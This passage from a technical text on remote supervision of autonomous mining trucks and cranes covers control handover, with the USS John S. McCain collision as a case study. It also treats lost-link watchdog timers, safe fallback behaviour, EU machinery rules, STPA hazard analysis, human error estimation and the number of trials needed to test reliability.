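Exactly one person or program must control each function during a handover. Otherwise, two stations might send a haul truck conflicting steering commands, or neither might steer it and the truck would keep following the last command it received. The controls at the two stations may also be in different positions. If the truck is rounding a bend with its wheels at 10 degrees and the new operator's joystick is centred, the wheels will straighten the moment control changes. Control engineers avoid this with "bumpless transfer", in which the receiving station copies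 the existing value before it takes over.

The situation includes whatever the previous operator was worried about, such as soft ground or a vehicle behind the machine. The time left is how long the new operator has before the machine must do something different. If the operator needs longer than that to notice the request, understand the situation and act, the machine should slow down or stop before asking for help.

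In a careful handover, one station offers control, the other accepts, and the first keeps control until the interface shows both operators that the transfer is complete. This fails if the first station has failed or its operator has collapsed, so someone else must also be able to take control alone. Making that too easy is also a problem, and it contributed to a fatal collision at sea.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

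Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. One sailor at the helm station was both steering and setting the speed. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" station, to take over the throttles. The crew made the transfer on touch screens.

Sailors could steer the USS John S McCain from five stations, according to the Singaporean investigation, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). In "backup manual" mode, any station could take control without permission from the one that had it. The computer-assisted modes required action at both stations. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the American reports, the captain preferred backup manual because he thought it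 gave a more direct connection to the steering, and other captains had told him they preferred it too.

The sequence below combines the Singaporean account with the NTSB's, as quoted by the trade magazine Professional Mariner.

| Time | What the crew did or believed | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | They meant to move only the throttles to the lee helm | Steering moved there too |
| About 5:21 | The helmsman reported a loss of steering | The rudders went from 3 degrees right to centre, and the ship began turning left |
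| About 5:22 | The lee helmsman pulled back a throttle to slow the ship | Only the left propeller slowed, to an ordered 44 revolutions a minute against 87 on the right, which tightened the turn |
| From 5:23 | Control passed back and forth between the bridge and a station at the stern for 26 seconds | The rudders briefly swung hard left |
| Just before 5:24 | The bridge had steering again and turned right | The tanker's bow hit the destroyer's left side |

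The USS John S McCain's collision with a tanker killed ten sailors and injured 48, although the destroyer's steering had worked throughout. The crew had about three minutes and 20 seconds between the mistaken transfer of control and the impact. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), whose findings the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, concluded that pressing an override button when steering seemed lost would have restored control and likely avoided the collision.

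Nobody pressed the button because the crew misunderstood what it did and which mode the ship was in. Soule recounts that the helmsman thought the button would send steering to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the system was already in backup manual. In fact, the mode had changed to computer-assisted at the moment steering control moved.

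The throttles went wrong in a similar way. They were normally "ganged", so that moving one moved both, but the transfer had separated them. The lee helmsman adjusted one, expecting both to move, but the other stayed where it was. The mismatch lasted more than a minute, although displays of propeller speed were visible from most of the bridge.

Accounts differ on why the rudder went hard left. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the stern station was already set to 33 degrees left when it took control. The Singaporean investigators described the movement as a deliberate test of the steering, while the NTSB called the input inadvertent. If the Navy's version is right, a bumpless transfer would have prevented that part of the accident.

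### What the Navy changed

The headline of Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* goes further than the NTSB did. The agency concluded that the touch-screen system's design made the errors more likely, but that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The lee helmsman had come from a ship with a different console and had not slept the night before. His qualification didn't require him to show that he could transfer control between stations, and the ship's written procedures didn't explain how. With so many causes, we can't tell from the accident how well a rested, trained crew would have coped with the same screens.

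The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles after surveying its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the existing controls "overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Task & Purpose reported that the Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020 and that the new throttles would complement the touch-screen system. The change took years to spread. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from the destroyer USS Fitzgerald practising on physical throttles that their own ship didn't yet have.

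A pair of levers lets the crew see and feel that one propeller is running faster than the other, but it doesn't stop somebody from moving the steering to the wrong station. Recommendations that address that more directly, in the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), include using computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, writing down how to transfer control, and requiring sailors to show they can do it.

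Another Navy document, Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, traces the uncontrolled turn to confusion about "who had control of what". Operators at a remote-control desk for haul trucks could have the same problem. If control of the steering, speed and brakes can be transferred separately, the desk should show who controls each one. It should also have a guarded button for emergency takeover that nobody uses for routine transfers.

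### Why automation removes the practice its rescuer needs

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why a handover from a machine to a person is difficult even when the controls are good. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A takeover tends to happen when something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But the automation has been doing the work that would have kept the operator in practice.

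Bainbridge cites studies of process operators changing a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators reached it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the resulting swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections.

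Even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens, according to the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

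Better automation makes the shortage of practice worse. Suppose a mine has 40 trucks running 20 hours a day, and each needs remote steering once every 100 hours. That makes

40 × 20 ÷ 100 = 8 takeovers a day.

If 12 operators share eight handovers a day, each operator gets one every day and a half. If the control AI improves until it needs a tenth as many handovers, each operator gets one every 15 days, and the remaining cases are probably the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

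*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, and later measurements support some parts of it better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

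So the loss of understanding may matter more than the loss of manual skill. However, airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot, whereas a mine may soon have operators who have never driven a truck. Bainbridge had the same worry about process plants, where the first people to supervise the automation had run the plant manually.

### How long a takeover takes

Measured takeover times depend heavily on what counts as taking over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when the car prompted them in non-emergency conditions. Drivers typically took about 4.5 seconds when they had been monitoring the car, with individual times ranging from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they had been reading a magazine, they typically took about 6 seconds.

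At 10 metres a second, a truck travels 45 metres in 4.5 seconds and 260 metres in 26. A designer who allows only the typical time gives about half the drivers too little time. These drivers were under no time pressure, which probably explains some of the longest times, and they would respond faster in an emergency. But they were sitting in the car and already facing the road. A remote operator may first have to find the right truck among several and work out why it needs help.

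An operator can also take hold of the controls much faster than they can understand what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately has far less information. On the McCain, the helmsman noticed that he no longer had steering about 20 seconds after it moved, but the crew needed more than two minutes to get useful steering back.

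### Keeping operators able to take over

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A mine could do this by having them steer a truck remotely on a quiet road. This reduces production somewhat and adds some risk, but it keeps them in practice on the actual machine.

If manual work isn't practical, operators need a simulator. A crude one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Training should also include the transfer of control itself. The NTSB found that a New York ferry captain was hampered by too little training on, and use of, a backup control system (Insurance Journal, 2014).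 He had switched to it mid-journey after feeling a propeller vibrate, and the ferry later struck a Manhattan pier.

Another approach, adaptive automation, gives the operator more or less of the work depending on how busy they are. In one early experiment that Bainbridge describes, a computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling manually, or when three tasks were waiting if an autopilot was running. In principle, this keeps the operator involved during quiet periods and helps during busy ones.

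Each adjustment is another handover, though, and it may happen when the operator is too busy to notice. Bainbridge stresses that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. She cites another study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Practising manual control at planned times is less elegant, but it gives the operator less to keep track of.

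### How a machine detects a lost link

A handover only works while the operator and the control AI can communicate. When the link fails, the machine can't rely on receiving a message about the failure, so it has to detect that messages have stopped arriving.

The usual way to detect a lost link is for the operator's station to send a short message, called a "heartbeat", at regular intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds. A timer on the machine, often called a watchdog, resets to zero each time a valid heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches its limit, say 0.5 seconds, the controller starts the fallback.

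The "alive" message should also carry a running number, so the controller can reject an old message that the network delivers twice, and an error check, so it can reject a damaged one. If the clocks are synchronised, a time stamp lets the controller detect a link that delivers every message on schedule but two seconds late. The timer should run in the controller or separate safety hardware, because a crashed control AI can't be relied on to detect its own failure.

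How much a heartbeat checks depends on what sends it. If the radio sends it, it shows only that the radio works, and the operator's screen may have frozen. If the program that displays the video and reads the joystick sends it, it also shows that this program is running. A switch that the operator must keep pressed checks the operator as well. The station needs its own timer for messages from the machine, because if the video freezes while a truck is moving, the truck will look parked.

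Suppose a truck is travelling at 10 metres a second when the heartbeats stop. The timer trips after 0.5 seconds, and the truck then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers

10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before the timer trips

and 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all. This leaves out the time the brakes take to respond. The 2.5 seconds that US mine rules allow the heaviest vehicles would add another 25 metres, five times as much as the timer.

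### False stops and late stops

A shorter timer stops the truck sooner after a real failure, but also stops it for harmless gaps in communication. If the network lost 1 per cent of heartbeats at random, a timer that tripped after two misses in a row would stop the truck about

36,000 × 0.01² = 3.6 times an hour.

A timer that needed five misses in a row would stop the machine needlessly about once in 30 years of continuous running. Real losses tend to come together, for instance when a truck passes behind a bank of rock, so this calculation greatly underestimates how often longer timers would cause needless stops. An engineer should log the actual gaps in the link on the site's roads. The table uses invented figures for such a log and assumes that each needless stop loses three minutes of work.

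| Timer | Distance to stop from 10 m/s | Needless stops in 100 hours | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 27 metres | 300 | 15 hours |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 metres | 40 | 2 hours |
| 1 second | 35 metres | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 45 metres | 2 | 6 minutes |

Lengthening the timer from 0.5 seconds to one saves an hour and a half of needless stops in every 100 hours, but the truck travels five metres further before it stops. If the site can guarantee only 30 metres of clear road, a truck with the longer timer has to keep below about 9.1 metres a second. On a road where trucks would otherwise run at 10, that is a 9 per cent loss of speed, which wastes more time than the needless stops did. In this example, the mine would do better to keep the shorter timer and improve the radio coverage behind the bank.

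The truck can also respond in stages, slowing down after a short gap in the link and braking fully after a longer one, so it loses little time if the link returns quickly. After a full stop, it should stay stopped, even if the link returns, until somebody has confirmed that the area is clear and then sent a new start command. This would make a repeat of the Western Australian near miss less likely.

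Partial failures are harder to handle. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because automation that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. Software that compensates for gaps in a slowly worsening link can hide the problem in the same way. The interface should therefore show how close the timer has come to tripping, so that an operator can move a truck out of an area with a poor link before it stops there.

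### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. It usually is for a conveyor or a stationary robot. An aircraft has to stay under control until it lands, and she used it as an example of a process that must be stabilised instead.

Many large machines can stop safely only in some situations. A truck that stops on a blind bend may cause a collision with the next one, and driverless taxis waiting in San Francisco's junctions added to the congestion. A crane should normally hold its load, but the load may then be left hanging over people. In a chemical plant, closing every valve could cut off cooling as well as fuel, so engineers choose whether each valve should open, close or stay put when it loses its signal. Even slowing down can be wrong if the machine does it unevenly, as happened with the McCain's propellers.

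The fallback can therefore depend on where the machine is and what it is doing. A truck on an open road could stop at once. One on a junction or a narrow ramp could continue at walking pace to a marked refuge, provided that its own sensors can detect obstacles and its stored map is current. If the sensors have failed or the map is out of date, stopping is probably the least bad choice. The fallback must not depend on the lost link, even for permission. The operator should know in advance which fallback the machine will use, because the screen cannot show it once the link is lost.

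How much of this a person can do depends on how quickly the failure develops. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was reasonable if the process could safely run on for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built. For failures between these two speeds, practised drills may give the operator time to make a proper diagnosis.

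### What the rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to receive information from it remotely and stop it safely, according to a paper for manufacturers by HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment.

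The section also lets this supervisor use the function only to start and stop the machine and to move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so the manufacturer again has to choose a timer, this time for how long the link can be silent before the function counts as inactive.

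The regulation covers machinery in general but excludes most road vehicles, seagoing ships and machines built specially for military use. It therefore doesn't cover a driverless taxi or a destroyer, but it would normally cover an off-road haul truck. A later software change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard, and it calls for new protective devices that alter the safety control system. A mine that planned to lengthen a lost-link timer from 0.5 seconds to five would be wise to check first whether the change meets this definition.

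The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 and also changed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, so in principle a manufacturer needs no separate assessment under that Act. The European Commission must instead adopt further rules for AI in machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Manufacturers designing a control AI now can therefore expect more detailed requirements.

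The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), addresses a narrower part of the problem by requiring a single point of control. While a technician is controlling a robot from a hand-held pendant, no other station may start it or take control away. The McCain's backup manual mode did let another station take control. The ISO rule protects someone standing beside the robot, who needs to be certain that a colleague at a distant screen can't move it.

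ISO 17757 covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, including their communications, positioning, obstacle detection and supervision. It treats the machine and its remote systems as one system, and largely leaves figures such as the length of a timer to a risk assessment. This is sensible because a stopping distance of 30 metres may be safe on one haul road and too long on another. But complying with the standard doesn't by itself show that a particular timer is short enough, so the mine still has to cut the link to a moving truck on a closed road and measure how far it travels before it stops.

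## Estimating and testing the reliability of the whole chain

Cutting the link to a moving truck tests only one way a command can fail. To judge the whole chain, an engineer has to list the other ways, estimate how often each occurs, and test the estimates that matter most.

### Listing the ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for making that list. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas (2018), starts from the accidents people want to prevent. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and the information that comes back, works out which commands could be unsafe, and then looks for what could cause them.

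A command is unsafe if, in a particular context and under the worst conditions, it leads to a hazard. The handbook distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table applies them to a remotely supervised crane lowering a container onto a lorry.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for "lower the container" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The control AI leaves the container hanging when the wind rises above the crane's limit |
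| Giving it causes the hazard | The control AI lowers the container while the lorry driver is standing underneath |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The control AI starts lowering before the container is over the lorry |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The control AI keeps lowering after the container has landed, and the ropes go slack |

A command can stop too soon or last too long only if it has a duration, so this category wouldn't apply to a single press of a release button. A command that carries a value can also have the wrong size or direction, which the handbook treats as a way of giving an unsafe command. The missing minus sign that made GPT-5 speed up a motor is an example. The handbook calls the four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a context, such as a driver getting out of the cab.

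Each example describes the real situation, or context, such as "while the driver is standing underneath", and leaves out the control AI's estimate of it. An incorrect estimate that the area is clear is a cause, and one unsafe command can have several causes. The container may block the camera, the picture may be late, or a remote assistant may have answered "clear" by mistake. The software may also treat an earlier "stop" as successful when it wasn't, which the handbook describes as a common flaw, especially when no feedback shows whether a command succeeded.

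Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts causes by where they arise. The decision may be wrong despite good information, or the information may be bad. A good command may also fail to get through properly, or the machine may respond badly to it. Sorting causes this way is useful for a remote link because the remedies differ. For example, a better camera helps with bad information but doesn't fix a sticking brake.

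Reversing each unsafe command gives a rule, such as "the control AI must not lower the container while anyone is underneath". The engineer must then ask which sensor could detect a person there. If none could, the engineer has found a gap before anyone builds the crane. Analysts treat the operator the same way, for instance by asking what happens if the operator presses "stop" too late. Berger's *STPA Guide* works through the method with an autonomous work machine, which is closer to a haul truck than the handbook's aircraft brakes are.

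STPA leaves out probability by design. An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. This prevents designers from using an optimistic guess to dismiss a danger, but it doesn't show them which danger to spend money on first.

### Where human error probabilities come from

The probability of a human error is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Few sites have enough records to calculate this for rare errors, so analysts estimate it using human reliability analysis, which the nuclear industry uses widely.

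One of the oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up each step's error probability in a handbook. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, allows for the chance that someone notices and corrects an error, and combines them into a probability for the whole task.

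*Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* describes a simpler method, SPAR-H, which starts from standard error rates for thinking and for acting. *SPAR-H*, an online summary of the method, lists these as 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. The analyst multiplies these rates by up to eight factors, including available time, stress and complexity.

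Suppose the crane's operator has to notice that the driver has walked under the container and then stop the crane. If the analyst decides that stress doubles the chance of error and a cluttered scene doubles it again, the estimate is

0.01 × 2 × 2 + 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.044,

or about one failure in 23. A second analyst who considers the stress normal would get half that. The multiplication is exact, but the multipliers are a matter of judgement.

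### How accurate the estimates are

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) summarises one of the more favourable tests, carried out by Barry Kirwan. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each of three methods including THERP, estimated the probabilities of 30 errors for which Kirwan already had figures, nearly all from observation. On average, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known value. For an error with a true rate of 1 per cent, any estimate from 0.1 to 10 per cent would be within that range. The errors came from routine tasks such as maintenance, and none involved diagnosing an unfamiliar problem, which a remote operator often has to do.

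Boring and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bernhard Zimolong that is closer to industrial machines. Forty-eight people ran a simulated batch manufacturing process and had to shut machines down in time for maintenance. They failed 2.9 per cent of the time. THERP's estimate was quite close, at 1.6 or 2.4 per cent depending on the multiplier. But the 2.9 per cent was an average over 12 sets of working conditions, and when judges ranked those conditions by difficulty, their ranking agreed poorly with the results. Some of the failures may also have been deliberate, because participants had a reason to delay a shutdown and finish more parts.

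In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 13 teams of analysts predicted how often reactor crews would fail at particular emergency tasks, and 14 crews then attempted the tasks in a simulator in Norway. One task was to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews succeeded in the basic version, but seven failed in a harder version, in which some of the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had failed.

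Even without the highest and lowest figures, the teams' estimates for the same task could differ by a factor of about 100. Many estimates were too low for the hardest tasks, partly because some analysts assumed that a crew with good procedures would have little trouble working out what was wrong. No method was consistently cautious, so an engineer can't treat any one method's results as a safe upper limit.

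Teams using the same method can also disagree. In a later American study (2016), the NRC had at least two teams use each method, and their estimates still differed. The spread was smaller than in the international study, perhaps because the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. But teams that agreed on a number sometimes had different reasons for it, so part of the agreement may have been luck. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes a newer general method that the NRC has since published.

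Engineers can use these estimates to tell whether an operator is likely to fail one time in ten or one time in 10,000. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a screen layout with a 99.5 per cent success rate from one with 99.7 per cent, so an engineer who needs to compare layouts that closely has to test both.

### Why an alarm response usually counts for a factor of ten

Process engineers use a rule of thumb for the same problem. In a layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a hazard would cause an accident, then reduce that frequency for each independent safeguard. They usually give an operator's response to an alarm one "credit", which means they assume it fails one time in ten, as in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, including the operator's response lowers the estimate to once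 in 100 years.

That may seem harsh when SPAR-H starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis. But the credit covers everything between the rising level and the closed valve. Suppose the level sensor fails 2 per cent of the time, the valve also fails 2 per cent of the time, and the operator has the 4.4 per cent error rate from the crane example. The chance that the whole response fails is

1 − 0.98 × 0.956 × 0.98 = 8.2 per cent,

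which is only slightly better than one in ten. Even a perfect operator would leave a failure rate of about 4 per cent, so this plant could not justify a hundredfold reduction by training alone.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm, while others allow a factor of 100. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot questions whether plants do enough to ensure that the response works 90 per cent of the time. If it works only 70 per cent of the time, the tank overflows about once in 33 years instead of once in 100.

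The response also has to be independent of whatever caused the problem. If a faulty sensor gives the control AI false readings and also controls the alarm, the operator may never hear the alarm. exida's *Using Alarms as a Layer of Protection* lists independence as a requirement for a valid layer, and alarm floods as something that can affect an operator's response. During the alarm flood at Toledo, a credit of ten for any one alarm would have greatly overstated the protection it provided.

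### Multiplying the steps together

An engineer with an estimate for each step can combine them for the whole link. Suppose the operator chooses the right command with probability 0.995, the network relays it correctly with probability 0.9999, and the control AI interprets it correctly with probability 0.97. These values are assumptions, although 0.97 is within the range that language models reached with typed commands to a bench controller. If the errors are independent, the probability that a command succeeds is

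0.995 × 0.9999 × 0.97 = 0.965.

If each command succeeds with probability 0.965, the probability that all 50 commands in a job succeed is 0.965⁵⁰, or about 0.17, so about five jobs in six will include at least one error.

If the control AI shows the operator what it is about to do, and the operator catches and corrects nine in ten of its misinterpretations, the probability of a correct interpretation rises to 0.997.

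| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices per 10,000 commands | 50 | 50 |
| Relay errors per 10,000 commands | 1 | 1 |
| Uncorrected misinterpretations per 10,000 commands | 300 | 30 |
| Probability that one command succeeds | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| Probability that 50 commands all succeed | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The operator's choice is now the largest source of error, and more read-back would do little to reduce it. Halving the number of wrong choices would raise the probability of 50 successes from 0.67 to 0.76. Halving the remaining misinterpretations instead would raise it only to 0.72, and a perfect network would leave it at 0.67.

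To have a 95 per cent chance of completing 50 commands without an error, the chain can fail only about once in 1,000 commands. Even with the check, it fails about eight times in 1,000.

### When the errors have a common cause

The multiplication assumes that an error at one step does not make an error at another more likely. A shared misunderstanding breaks that assumption, for instance when the operator and the control AI both rely on last week's survey of the dump.

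Suppose that one misinterpretation in three comes from a source the operator shares, and that the check catches none of these but still catches nine in ten of the others. Of 300 misinterpretations in 10,000 commands, 100 + 20 = 120 get through, instead of 30. The probability that 50 commands all succeed is then about 0.42, compared with 0.67 under independence.

Adding a second check may help less than expected for the same reason. If two people each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, together they miss 1 per cent. THERP has a formula for closely related actions, in which the probability that the second fails after the first has failed is

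(1 + N) ÷ 2,

where N is its usual probability of failure. With N = 0.1, the second person misses 55 per cent of the errors that got past the first, and together they miss 5.5 per cent. Two operators who look at the same screen, after the same training, might well be that closely related.

THERP's allowance for dependence can also be too pessimistic. In one of the NRC's simulated emergencies, seven of ten crews started an emergency cooling procedure too late to meet the first deadline. Most analysts predicted that a crew that missed this deadline would be quite likely to miss the next one, but all seven met it. By then, the situation had changed and given the crews new information. Seven crews are too few to rule out a high failure rate, since even if the true rate were 35 per cent, all seven would succeed about one time in 20. Still, the result suggests that a second check is most valuable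 when it uses information the first one lacked, such as live video after a check against the map.

Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose the control AI misinterprets no commands on nine shifts out of ten, but on the tenth it confuses two trucks with similar names and gets 30 per cent of commands wrong. The average is still 3 per cent. With 50 commands per shift, about 70 per cent of shifts now pass without an error anywhere in the chain, instead of 17 per cent, but the bad shift has about 15 misinterpretations. An engineer who looks only at the average can't tell whether to make a general check or rename a truck.

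### How many trials a test needs

A small test can easily make a machine look more reliable than it is. With typed commands, GPT-5 mini scored 49 out of 50, an observed error rate of 2 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, one such test in 30 would still produce no more than one error. The score is therefore compatible with an error rate that an operator would find exasperating.

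To show that the error rate is below some limit p, the simplest test is a run of trials without any error. If the true rate were p, the probability of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of trials. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
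| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

About 3,000 trials take 25 hours in a simulator at 30 seconds each, or 500 hours with a real truck at ten minutes each. If one error occurs, the engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim, and must have planned for that possibility before the test.

A good system can also fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, the chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error is only about 22 per cent. If a company repeats the test until the system passes and reports only that run, the result justifies much less than 95 per cent confidence.

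The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Saying "go to the north dump" 3,000 times to software that always responds the same way counts as only one trial. Trials with twelve operators, 250 each, reveal little about how well the system will work for a thirteenth who uses different words. A new version of the control AI also needs new trials, at least for the steps that the change could affect.

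Tests with people are therefore better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones. According to the NRC, when none of 14 crews failed at a task, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.01 and 13 per cent. Its analysts also ranked the tasks by difficulty by studying how the crews had worked, including delays and confusion that didn't end in failure. Similarly, an engineer testing a crane can record how close the container came to the driver, as well as whether it hit anything.

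Testing the steps separately makes it easier to run many trials. Software can replay thousands of recorded commands to the control AI overnight, without a crane connected, leaving the operators' time for tests of their own choices and checks. Combining the separate results still requires the multiplication above, which assumes that the steps are independent, so the engineer also needs some trials of the whole chain.

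The STPA list shows where to concentrate the trials. If somebody stands under the container in one lift out of 5,000, a random sample of 3,000 lifts will probably contain no such case. Testers can put a dummy there in hundreds of lifts. Each dangerous case should have a safe counterpart, as in the paired tests of machine states.

### Finding the bottleneck in a working system

Once the machine is running, its records can replace many of the assumed values. The basic measurement is how long the machine waits and why. The software records when the machine needs a decision, when the operator turns to it, when the operator enters a command, when the command arrives, and when the machine starts to move. The computers' clocks have to agree, because a wrongly set clock can look like a network delay.

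The following figures are invented, for a crane that works a ten-hour shift.

| Where the time went | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Useful work | 510 |
| Waiting for the operator to turn to the crane | 42 |
| The operator studies the pictures | 18 |
| The operator enters the command | 9 |
| Messages cross the network | 1 |
| The control AI plans the movement | 6 |
| Redoing work after a misunderstood command | 14 |

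Halving the wait for the operator would save 21 minutes, so the crane could do the same work in 579 minutes, or about 3.6 per cent more in a full shift. A control AI that planned instantly and misunderstood nothing would save 20 minutes. Removing the network delay would save only one minute, so the network is clearly not the bottleneck here. Whether the bottleneck is the operator or the control AI depends on what each improvement costs, and an extra operator on every shift may cost more than better software.

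Time alone doesn't show why work went wrong, so a reviewer also has to label the cause whenever an operator cancels, repeats or changes a command. The reviewer can use the log and the video to do this. The operator may have chosen the wrong command, the message may have been lost, or the control AI may have misunderstood it. The crane may have carried out a correct plan badly, or the screen may have shown the wrong state. Some changes don't correct an error, for example when a lorry has arrived in a different lane.

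This record leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A second reviewer can estimate their number by checking the same shifts without seeing the corrections. If operators corrected 40 errors and the reviewer finds 30, of which 20 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The operators and the reviewer together found 50 errors, so both missed about ten others. This estimate is too low if they overlook the same kinds of error, which is likely when they look at the same camera pictures.

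The engineer then changes one step at a time in simulation. One trial could use a larger display, and another a control AI that asks more questions. To find out how much the work would improve with better interpretation, the engineer can have an experienced crane driver carry out the same commands in place of the control AI. If the work hardly improves, a more capable language model probably won't help much either.

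Simulation is necessary because the steps affect one another. Cutting the time an operator spends on each command also shortens the queue for every other crane, so the saving may be larger than the one estimated from the log. It may be smaller if managers then give the operator more cranes. After each improvement to the real system, the engineer has to measure again because the bottleneck may have moved, as it did in the calculation with the check.

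### A published example

Crandall and Cummings (2008) followed much of this procedure in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, using simulated vehicles and the maze task from their earlier fan-out study. The study that tested the model had 64 participants.

The researchers used records from one version of the system to measure how a vehicle behaved with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator took to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator chose next. They put these measurements into a simulation, which reproduced the observed results. The simulation also predicted reasonably well the results with a different interface or more automated vehicles, which the researchers checked against data from people who had used those versions.

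In earlier work with the same simulator, Crandall and Cummings found that a model needed measures of how operators divided their attention among vehicles, as well as of interaction and neglect, to predict results well. This may help explain why the basic fan-out formula did poorly, since it doesn't account for which machine the operator attends to.

They also sorted the operators' commands into three types: sending a vehicle into the maze, helping it pick up an object, and changing its route or task. People with six vehicles and people with eight divided their work among these types in much the same way until the last minute. Then those with eight changed routes much more often, because they had sent in more vehicles than they could manage and were trying to get them out, often too late.

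Sorting these operators' commands showed that much of their late work came from earlier decisions to send in too many vehicles. A simple count of commands would have shown only that the operators were busy, and might have led a designer to give them faster controls. The interface already alerted operators when a vehicle needed help, but it didn't suggest which one to help first. Crandall and Cummings therefore used the simulation to look for a better order, as the basis for a decision aid.

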